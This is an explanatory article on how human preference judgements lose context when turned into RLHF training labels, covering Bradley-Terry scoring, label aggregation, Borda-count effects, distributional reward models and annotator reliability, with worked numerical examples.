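# What situational information is lost when human feedback becomes a training label

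## How does a human judgement become a training label, and where is information dropped?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is now one of several stages in training language models.

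Annotators, the people who judge the answers, may be paid workers on a data platform, specialists such as programmers or clinicians, or ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. The context of a judgement includes the annotator's knowledge, available time, instructions and idea, perhaps vague, of who wants the answer. The training data usually keep only a label, which records the preferred answer and the rejected one. Context that influenced the label but does not reach the model trained on it is called hidden context, and a formal theory describes its effect on the model.

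### From comparison to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and fine-tune it on example questions and answers until it responds to requests. Second, they sample two or more answers to the same prompt, ask annotators which is better, and use the results to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, the policy, the model the developers want to improve, generates answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgements and hard optimization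 exposes its errors.

In that last step, the reward model scores answers that no person has judged, using only what it learned from the labels. Any information missing from the labels stays missing for the rest of training unless the developers supply it another way.

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

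$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73 that an annotator will choose A. Training then calculates a penalty, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice recorded in the label. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the scores by a larger amount. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding ten points to both would not change the probability or the loss.

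With plain win-or-lose labels, the score gap in the formula reflects how often people choose an answer but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose many annotators judge the same pair and the reward model can fit their choices exactly. If nine in ten choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If six in ten choose A, it is the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4. The gap is larger in the first case even if the nine found A only slightly tidier and the six thought B was dangerous.

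Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Developers train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO's simplicity made it popular with groups on small budgets. But it uses the same pairs, and its derivation relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, so it does not recover the lost context.

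### Where people still judge

Much of this work no longer needs a person. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, and developers train directly on the outcome. Where no such check exists, they can use another AI model to choose between two answers, or to mark one answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a model has usually drafted for that prompt. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent. Model-written text has also largely replaced human-written example answers, except on some of the hardest problems.

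AI has replaced human annotators least smoothly in preference data. According to Lambert, academic experiments often find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but systematically biased. Some newer methods therefore send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

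Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to annotate data even though they had access to the strongest models. This is good evidence that the companies find such judgements worth paying for, but weaker evidence about how much of the training signal the judgements supply.

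Developers' documents confirm that they use human feedback in training, but don't give the scale. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, as does Google's training data summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers. According to the passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, these workers select preferred outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The card for the later Claude Opus 5 has a section under the same heading. Lambert acknowledges in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is not public.

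Users supply judgements too. Chat applications sometimes show two answers side by side and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Some companies train on these clicks, and others use them only to compare models.

AI graders also rely on people to write the principles they apply and to set the correct answers in the tests used to evaluate them. Unlike an annotator's thinking, though, an AI grader's instructions are text that the developer can store with every label. For human labels, even the written guidelines tend to go missing.

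### One judgement, from screen to training file

Suppose a children's nurse works some evenings as an annotator for a data platform. She is comparing two answers to a user who asks how much paracetamol to give a daughter with a fever. Answer A explains that the dose depends on body weight, asks what the girl weighs and gives the daily maximum. Answer B gives one dose without asking anything, in a warm tone and a neat layout. The project guideline, now in its third version, tells annotators to favour answers that a user can act on at once. The nurse has four minutes and no reference book. She pictures a tired parent with a toddler, remembers an overdose she once treated, and marks A as much better, although a literal reading of the guideline could favour B. In the comment box she writes that B could be dangerous for a small child.

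The platform stores her worker number, the time of submission, her score and her comment. The toddler and the remembered overdose exist nowhere but in her head. Her profession is in the file from her job application, which stays with the platform when the week's batch goes to the AI developer. The developer's engineers turn "much better" into "preferred" and leave the comment in a column that the training program does not load. What remains has three fields:

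$$(\text{prompt},\ \text{chosen} = A,\ \text{rejected} = B).$$

If the reward model scored B one point higher than A, this label produces the loss of 1.31 calculated above, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. A bored student who picked A at random under a different guideline would have produced the same three fields and the same changes to the scores.

The three fields are also equally consistent with several lessons. Training might reinforce dosing by weight, asking the user a question, a sober tone, or length. The nurse's comment would have shown which of these she meant.

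### Four points of loss

Information disappears at four points along this route, and the difference between them decides whether anyone could get it back.

Whether the nurse could look anything up, and whom she thought she was helping, went unrecorded because the form had no place for them. The form's design limits how much information any later step can preserve. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is at the low end, recording a single bit. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about whether AI agents handle personal information properly, is close to the high end. Its annotators tick separate boxes for each answer to show whether it leaks something sensitive or omits something relevant. They also choose on a five-point scale and explain the choice in writing. The page reveals an AI-generated comparison of the two answers only after they have submitted all this, so they make their first judgement without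 the AI's opinion on the screen. The researchers also had a language model check whether each written explanation argued for the side the annotator had picked, which would be impossible with a click alone.

Other facts are recorded somewhere but not stored with the labels. The clearest example is the instructions given to annotators. Lambert tells students in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a laboratory and its data vendor agree on long documents full of priorities and corner cases, which outsiders normally never read. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, its influential 2022 model, but later deleted them; a recovered copy still circulates. Without the instructions, a label is hard to interpret, because projects that instruct annotators differently can produce files in the same format. For the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic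 Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were told to follow their own opinion, whereas other projects tell annotators to apply a rubric.

Developers also publish little about their annotators. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found limited detail on how developers select and train annotators, or on how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Older documents contained more detail. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported about 40 contractors, roughly half of them in Southeast Asia and nine in ten with a university degree. Chalkidis found nothing further for GPT-4 and its successors. Even the InstructGPT figures describe the workforce as a whole, so readers can't use them to identify which labels about drug doses came from a nurse. Secrecy is part of the reason for these gaps, but vendors' standard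 contracts also often forbid the buyer to release the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind them.

At the third point, the people who train the model receive the information but leave it out. A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input. For InstructGPT, annotators scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as harmful advice, but Chalkidis found no sign that OpenAI used the scores or the flags to fit the reward model, which relied on the ranking alone. Anthropic's early annotators could state how strongly they preferred an answer, but the company discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

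Anthropic had the strength of each preference but chose not to train on it. It then published some 160,000 of these comparisons as pairs of accepted and rejected answers, without the preference strengths, so anyone who downloads the dataset can't choose whether to train on them.

Strength is also the item that developers have tried hardest to keep. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference before computing the loss, so that a strong preference demanded a wide gap:

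$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)}}.$$

With a score difference of 1 and no margin, the loss is 0.31, as before. A margin of 3 raises it to 2.13, and training keeps pushing the scores apart long after the loss without a margin would be close to zero. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as training grew in scale. This counts against the assumption that discarding any fact does significant harm. But the result covers only one kind of context, used in one way, and is little evidence about the effect of discarding the annotator's expertise or the intended user.

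The fourth loss happens when developers merge several annotators' judgements into one label. Wang and colleagues describe a careful version of the procedure. Three to five people rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and give a brief reason. If anyone marks both answers as invalid, the team discards the item. Otherwise it keeps the three scores closest together. If those differ by more than two points, it discards the item; if not, it averages them and rounds to a whole number. Items that round to zero stay in the published dataset but are not used to train the reward model.

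Suppose the nurse and three annotators with no medical training rate the same pair of responses. She gives −3, while the others like B's friendly directness and give 1, 1 and 2. The procedure keeps those three scores because they are closest together, averages them to 1.33 and rounds to a label of 1, meaning B is slightly better. The nurse's score is dropped as an outlier, and the label records the opposite preference. The same thing would happen to an outlying score from a careless annotator, even though the nurse was the only one who knew the subject. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by recruiting people with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills for science, code and multilingual items, but 46% of their data come from a general pool with lower entry requirements.

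Merging also makes annotators look more unanimous than they were. In the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the raw scores had a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Removing outliers and items that averaged to zero raised it to 0.878. The items that averaged to zero, for instance because one annotator slightly preferred A and another slightly preferred B, made up 22% of the samples. A developer who sees only the final labels cannot tell that these disagreements occurred.

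The defence of merging is that much disagreement is error, and the results give it some support. Reward models trained on the newer dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a standard test, and Wang and colleagues report an improvement of roughly ten percentage points over earlier reward models on that test and a second one. Filtering therefore did not ruin the data. But such tests measure agreement with a fixed answer key, so their scores are weak evidence about prompts where competent people disagree because they have different users in mind.

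Judgements of harm show most clearly how much a merged label can depend on who the annotators are. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as a sign that many responses were never real preferences, in which case filtering would improve the data. Some of the inconsistent annotators may also have read the question differently each time. The majority label can't help decide between these explanations, because it doesn't record who was in the majority.

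The table shows where each main kind of context is usually lost. It is a judgement about common practice, and a careful project can keep more of the context in any row.

| Context | In the nurse's case | Usual point of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Children's nurse | Not passed on; averaged away in a mixed pool |
| Time | Four minutes | Never recorded, or not passed on |
| What was visible | Two answers, no reference book | Never recorded |
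| Instructions | Third version of the guideline | Not passed on |
| Intended user | Parent of a toddler | Never recorded |
| Stakes | Possible overdose | Never recorded |
| Strength of preference | "Much better" | Not given to the model; blurred by averaging |
| Reasons | B could be dangerous for a small child | Often never recorded; otherwise not given to the model |

The information in the last two rows is the easiest to recover, since open datasets already include preference strengths and written reasons, and a developer needs only a training method that uses them. Recovering the instructions and the annotators' expertise depends on a vendor or laboratory agreeing to release the information it holds. There is usually no record of the intended user or the stakes, so a developer can only ask future annotators for them.

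## What does a reward model learn when the context is hidden?

The nurse had a toddler in mind when she preferred answer A, but another annotator might have pictured a teenager and chosen B. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that these scores rank answers by a kind of vote count, and that this ranking can differ sharply from one based on the average benefit to the people concerned.

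They write the utility of an answer, meaning how good it is on some numerical scale, as $u(a,z)$. Here $a$ is the answer together with its prompt, and $z$ is the hidden context: the annotator's identity, the version of the guideline, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. Each comparison comes with its own value of $z$, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility for that value. The share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ is then

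$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties counted as half a win. The reward model learns a score $r(a)$, which has no $z$ in it. A clash of values between two annotators and a slip of one annotator's finger both enter the formula as $z$. That makes the theory very general, but it gives no guidance on which hidden contexts ought to change the answer.

### The grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. One question is whether an answer should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

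Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the answer includes grant information, because it wastes their time, and 20% gain 10 units, because it tells them how to pay for college. The average effect is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2.$$

Including the grant information is better on average, but the answer that includes it loses 80% of the comparisons. The best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.8, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 below the alternative. If the poorer students gained 1,000 units instead of 10, the average benefit would rise to 199.2, but the labels would stay the same.

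Training the policy can then enlarge the error. At the ideal end point of training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{k\,r(a)}$, where $k$ is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). If the starting model mentions the grant half the time, the trained policy mentions it 20% of the time with $k=1$ and only 1.5% with $k=3$.

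The example assumes that people always choose what is better for them. Real annotators are less consistent, which helps a little because they are least consistent when their preferences are weak. If each user instead chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own utilities, those who lose 1 unit from the grant answer still pick it 27% of the time, while those who gain 10 pick it almost always. The grant answer then wins about 42% of comparisons. It would win a bare majority if the wealthier users lost only half a unit.

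### Why the scores follow a vote count

With two answers, the majority decides. With more, Bradley-Terry training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an answer is its average share of wins against all $n$ candidate answers, counting half a win against itself:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

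The reason lies in how training moves a score. Write $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the Bradley-Terry formula. When every pair is equally common in the data, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of $a$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{b \neq a}\Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) - p(a,b)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the share of wins that the current scores predict for $a$ against $b$, and the second is the share that $a$ actually won. Training raises $r(a)$ if the scores predict too few wins for $a$ overall, and lowers it if they predict too many. Training settles when every answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so its predicted total is higher. The answer with more actual wins must therefore end up with the higher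 score.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied the result to hidden context in RLHF.

One of their proofs uses an example with three answers. 60% of users value answer A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. 90% value B at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. The last column gives the scores that best fit the comparisons between these answers, with C's score set to zero.

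| Answer | Average utility | Share of wins | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.33 | 0 |

A has the highest average, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still gets the top score because people choose it over C so often. The fitted scores imply that 54% of people would choose B over A, but 60% chose A. No set of scores can match all three percentages, so the fitted scores are wrong for every pair.

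Without C, A would come first. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether the developer sampled C, and collecting more labels doesn't remove that dependence. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that DPO has the same weakness. They also took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, about one in five, and the top option changed for 136. The effect therefore occurs with preferences estimated from real survey data, though the one-in-five figure doesn't carry over to RLHF because survey options are not chatbot answers.

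A version of this problem arises in chatbot training because language models tend to produce many variants of the same few answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one answer can shift the scores of the others. In the table, extra copies of C would help B. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but this requires a definition of closeness.

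The voting rule changes again if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. The scores then rank answers by how many majority contests each one wins, which is called the Copeland rule. A would come first in the table. The grant answer would do worse than before, because every label would go against it instead of four in five.

Borda count also has the advantage of favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. However, the answers it favours tend to be bland. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium length. Training favours medium summaries, although both extremes have a higher average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that giving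 full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging utilities also assumes that one student's 10 and another's 1 lie on the same scale, which comparisons alone can't establish.

Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. An annotator who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by marking C as better than B. The 2026 paper *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes later work on training methods that reduce this incentive.

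### When the average ranking survives

A reward model can still rank answers by average utility when the context is hidden. Let $\bar u(a)$ be the average utility of answer $a$ over all contexts, and let $\varepsilon(a) = u(a,z) - \bar u(a)$ be its deviation from that average in context $z$. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 shows that the learned scores give this ranking if the deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition that normal and uniform noise both satisfy. Under these conditions, if A is better than B on average, A is at least as likely as B to beat any third answer and more likely than not to beat B, so it wins more comparisons.

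Haste and inattention may nearly meet this condition, although an annotator's reliability can also vary with the kind of answer. Where the condition holds, the only effect of the hidden context is that the developer needs more labels. The grant example does not meet the condition, because the grant answer's utility is 8.8 above its average for poorer students and 2.2 below it for the others, while the alternative has the same utility for everyone. The paracetamol answers don't meet it either, because the danger of the fixed dose depends on the child's weight, while the answer that asks for the weight is about equally safe for any child.

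The ranking is also correct when one answer is better than another for every value of the hidden context $z$, because the better answer then has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this to learn from people who agree on some preferences but differ on others.

Even this guarantee assumes a reward model that can set each answer's score freely. A real one calculates all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examined reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features. Its main negative result, as Halpern and colleagues summarize it, is that such a model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Borda count is therefore only an approximation for the reward models that developers train.

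### What no method can recover

Theorem 3.4 shows that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average ranking from these labels. The proof uses two answers and two populations. A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. B wins half the comparisons in both populations, so even with unlimited labels, any method receives the same data from each and must produce the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to annotators who choose with some randomness.

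The theorem does not quantify the loss, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured its worst case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average a method delivers. They assumed that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by $\beta$, a measure of how decisive people are. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio lower than about $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 5$, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the exact limit is 2.53. So for any method, some population gets at most about 40% of the average utility it could have had.

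RLHF and DPO do worse than the limit. Their worst-case ratio is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ once the penalty for moving away from the starting model is included. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. Without using scores, it trains the policy so that its answers hold up in comparisons against those of any rival policy.

The theorems prove that the damage can be large in the worst case, but ordinary cases can be much milder. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's public comparison data to simulate three kinds of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model trained on the anonymous mixture still ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average. When all three kinds of user judged each pair and training used only unanimous verdicts, the figure rose by about four percentage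 points, to 93.9%. For DPO, it rose by a similar amount, from 67.4% to 71.7%.

### Learning a distribution instead of a score

If one number can't represent a divisive answer, a reward model might output a range of values instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a probability distribution over utilities. One version outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve. The other, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values.

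Both versions train on the same labels as before, with no record of context, and estimate the spread from the pattern of wins. An answer of steady quality beats nearly every weaker answer and loses to nearly every stronger one. If an answer is excellent in one context and useless in another, it wins about half its comparisons regardless of the opponent, and a wide distribution fits that pattern best.

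The researchers first checked this on artificial data in which each answer is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility is the number itself. At 0.8 and above, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The answer 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than 0.7 but a lower Borda count (0.5 compared with 0.8). The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed Borda count, and the distributional models gave wide distributions to answers above 0.8.

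The main experiment used Anthropic's early comparison data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. When a developer trains a single reward model on both parts, the question that the annotator was answering becomes hidden context.

At first, the models could infer from the prompt which question the annotator had answered, because the harmlessness data consisted mostly of prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective to prevent this, so their results come from data with a sharper conflict than the original contained. The first attempt also shows that an unrecorded fact does little harm when the model can infer it from the prompt.

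They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and tested the resulting reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the harmful response got the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test pairs in which the response that annotators had marked as more helpful got the higher score.

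| Labels used in training | Reward model | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both kinds | Standard | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both kinds | Mean and variance | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Both kinds | Mean and variance, risk-averse | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Both kinds | Categorical | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Both kinds | Categorical, risk-averse | 66.2% | 13.4% |

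The model trained only on harmlessness labels identified helpful answers no better than chance. The model trained on both kinds of label identified them much more accurately, but it scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs.

The risk-averse rows compare answers by the 1st percentile of their reward distributions instead of the mean. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while a safe refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −1.33, compared with −0.20 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher under this rule. In the experiment, the categorical model using this rule failed on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its accuracy was two percentage points lower.

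All of that gain came from the caution, since both distributional models failed more often than the standard one when judged by their mean scores. The researchers also did not train a policy on any of these scores, so the jailbreak rates describe the reward models' choices between ready-made responses, not how a chatbot would behave.

The distributions can also warn a developer about hidden context. The statistic $r^2$ estimates how much of the variation in utility comes from differences between the answers, and the rest is attributed to hidden context. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 on the helpful labels, 0.77 on the harmless labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the labels lowered $r^2$ in both versions. But 0.53 was the result for the combined labels in one version and for the harmless labels alone in the other, so a developer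 could not diagnose a dataset from a single value without something to compare it with.

This 2023 result came from a small model and partly artificial labels, and the original method did badly on real disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance method agreed with annotators' choices only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, while standard Bradley-Terry models trained on merged labels reached 66% and 68%.

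Zhang and colleagues then revised the method, and its accuracy rose to match the standard models. It also became better at identifying pairs on which annotators sharply disagreed, scoring 0.62 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard models scored slightly below chance. Besides changing the training loss, they trained on ties and on the difference between slight and strong preferences, which the 2023 method ignored. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from keeping more of what the annotators reported.

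### Which answer suits which case?

If distributional learning worked perfectly on the grant example, it would assign the grant answer a value of −1 with 80% probability and +10 with 20% probability. The developer would learn that users differ, but not that the 20% are the students from poorer families, and the chatbot still couldn't identify which users to tell about the grant.

Making the chatbot risk-averse does not solve this. In the worst 1% of cases, the grant answer is worth −1 and leaving the information out is worth 0, so a risk-averse chatbot leaves it out. But one could equally set the grant answer to 0 and leaving the information out to +1 for most users and −10 for a few, and the same chatbot would then include it. Both descriptions produce the same comparisons, so with only these two answers, the labels aren't enough to determine which choice is the risky one.

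Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, raise a related objection about sequences of decisions. Suppose options A and B are each worth 10 to one group and 0 to another, and option C is worth 0 to the first group and 10 to the second. If the groups are the same size, all three options have the same distribution of values. Choosing A and then B gives the first group 20 and the second nothing, while choosing B and then C gives each group 10. Separate distributions for each option can't show this difference because they don't record that the same people gain from A and B. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this matters less when the aim is only to spot a single risky response from a language model.

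Their alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which could represent one group's view of all the answers. The method starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded preferences in a random order. It discards the candidates that get the first preference wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one is left. It skips any preference that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Repeating this with new random orders selects a varied set of candidates, because the order determines which of two contradictory preferences is applied first. The method then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the process. It aims for Pareto-optimal functions, meaning that no other candidate does at least as well on every preference and better on some.

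Without risk aversion, averaging the scores across the set gave a failure rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1% on the jailbreak test. Judging answers by the lowest tenth of the scores lowered the failure rate to 15.0%, slightly worse than the risk-averse categorical model's 13.4%. The gap is about three pairs on a test of this size. The set's main advantage is that a developer can pick the function that fits a particular group. In an artificial test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did this for two groups with a small number of extra preferences from each, but they had to know that each group's preferences belonged together.

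The platform often already has a record of which labels came from the same person. The nurse's worker number would identify her labels, even to a developer who knew nothing else about her. Shirali and colleagues proved that pairs of labels from the same person are enough to estimate how much preferences vary, and they used the estimate to correct DPO. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the full mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. They add that the time an annotator takes can indicate how strong a preference is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated judgements per user and task a developer would need to recover the average ranking.

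The impossibility theorem therefore applies to anonymous win-or-lose labels, and even adding a random identifier for the person who gave each label weakens the theorem. The identifier shows which judgements came from the same person, but not whether that person was a nurse, was poor, or was thinking of a toddler. To give a new user a suitable answer, the model needs such facts as input, both in training and when it responds.

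## How much do the annotator's knowledge, time and view of the facts matter?

In the grant example, users disagreed because they needed different things. Annotators who all want the same thing, such as a safe dose for a child, can still disagree if some are better able to recognize it. An annotator may lack the nurse's training, have too little time to check, or see only part of what the AI did.

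### A reliability parameter

Researchers usually represent an annotator's accuracy with a reliability parameter $\beta$, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Gölz and colleagues used one $\beta$ for a whole population, but here each annotator has their own. When A is better by 1, an annotator with $\beta = 3$ chooses it 95% of the time, and one with $\beta = 1$ chooses it 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0$, the annotator chooses each answer half the time. With $\beta = -1$, the annotator chooses the worse answer 73% of the time.

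Standard training assumes the same $\beta$ for every annotator. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three influential RLHF projects made this assumption even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Suppose half the annotators have $\beta = 3$ and the other half guess. If A is better than B by 1, it wins 72.6% of comparisons, and the best-fitting score gap is 0.98. If A is better by 2, it wins 74.9%, and the gap is 1.09. The real difference doubles, but the fitted gap grows by only 12%. It can never exceed 1.10, because the guessers keep A's share of wins below 75%. No single value of $\beta$ reproduces this pattern, and Shirali and colleagues proved that this is true of mixtures in general. The scores still rank the answers correctly, so a developer who pools careful annotators with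 guessers mainly loses information about how much better one answer is.

The damage is worse if annotators' reliability depends on what they are comparing. Suppose that correctness is worth 2 and a neat layout is worth 1. Annotators have $\beta = 0.25$ when two answers differ only in correctness, which is hard to check, and $\beta = 2$ when they differ only in layout. They then choose the better answer more often than not in both cases, picking the correct answer 62% of the time and the neat answer 88% of the time. The learned gaps are $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ for correctness and $2 \times 1 = 2$ for layout. A reward model that adds these up scores a neat wrong answer 1.5 higher than an untidy correct one, although the neat answer is worth 1 less.

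### Noise and bias

When $\beta$ is zero or above, an annotator's errors are noise, and a developer can average them out by collecting more labels on the same pair. If annotators choose the wrong answer more often than the right one, their errors are a bias, and collecting more labels makes the result worse.

Suppose 80% of annotators are novices who choose the correct answer 35% of the time, perhaps because the wrong one is friendlier and more direct. The other 20% are experts who choose it 95% of the time. The correct answer's share of wins is

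$$0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.47.$$

The majority of a large group therefore picks the wrong answer. If the developer draws annotators at random and takes a majority vote, the label is right 44% of the time with five annotators, 27% with 101 and 3% with 1,001. If the novices had guessed instead, the correct answer would have won 59% of comparisons, and a vote of 101 annotators would have been right 97% of the time.

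A developer who knew which annotators were experts could weight each vote by the logarithm of that person's odds of being right. An expert's vote would count for 2.94 and a novice's for −0.62, since a novice's choice is mild evidence for the other answer. In a group of one expert and four novices, the expert would always decide the label, so the developer would get the same labels by ignoring the novices, and 95% of those labels would be right.

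A developer who doesn't know which annotators are experts can still use the platform's worker IDs. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses them to learn a value like $\beta$ for each annotator together with the reward model. Training follows an annotator's choices if the value is positive, gives them little weight if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. In simulations, the method found the right ranking in all 200 runs when three annotators were reliable and one systematically preferred the worse option. It failed in all 200 runs when only one was reliable and the other three were systematically wrong.

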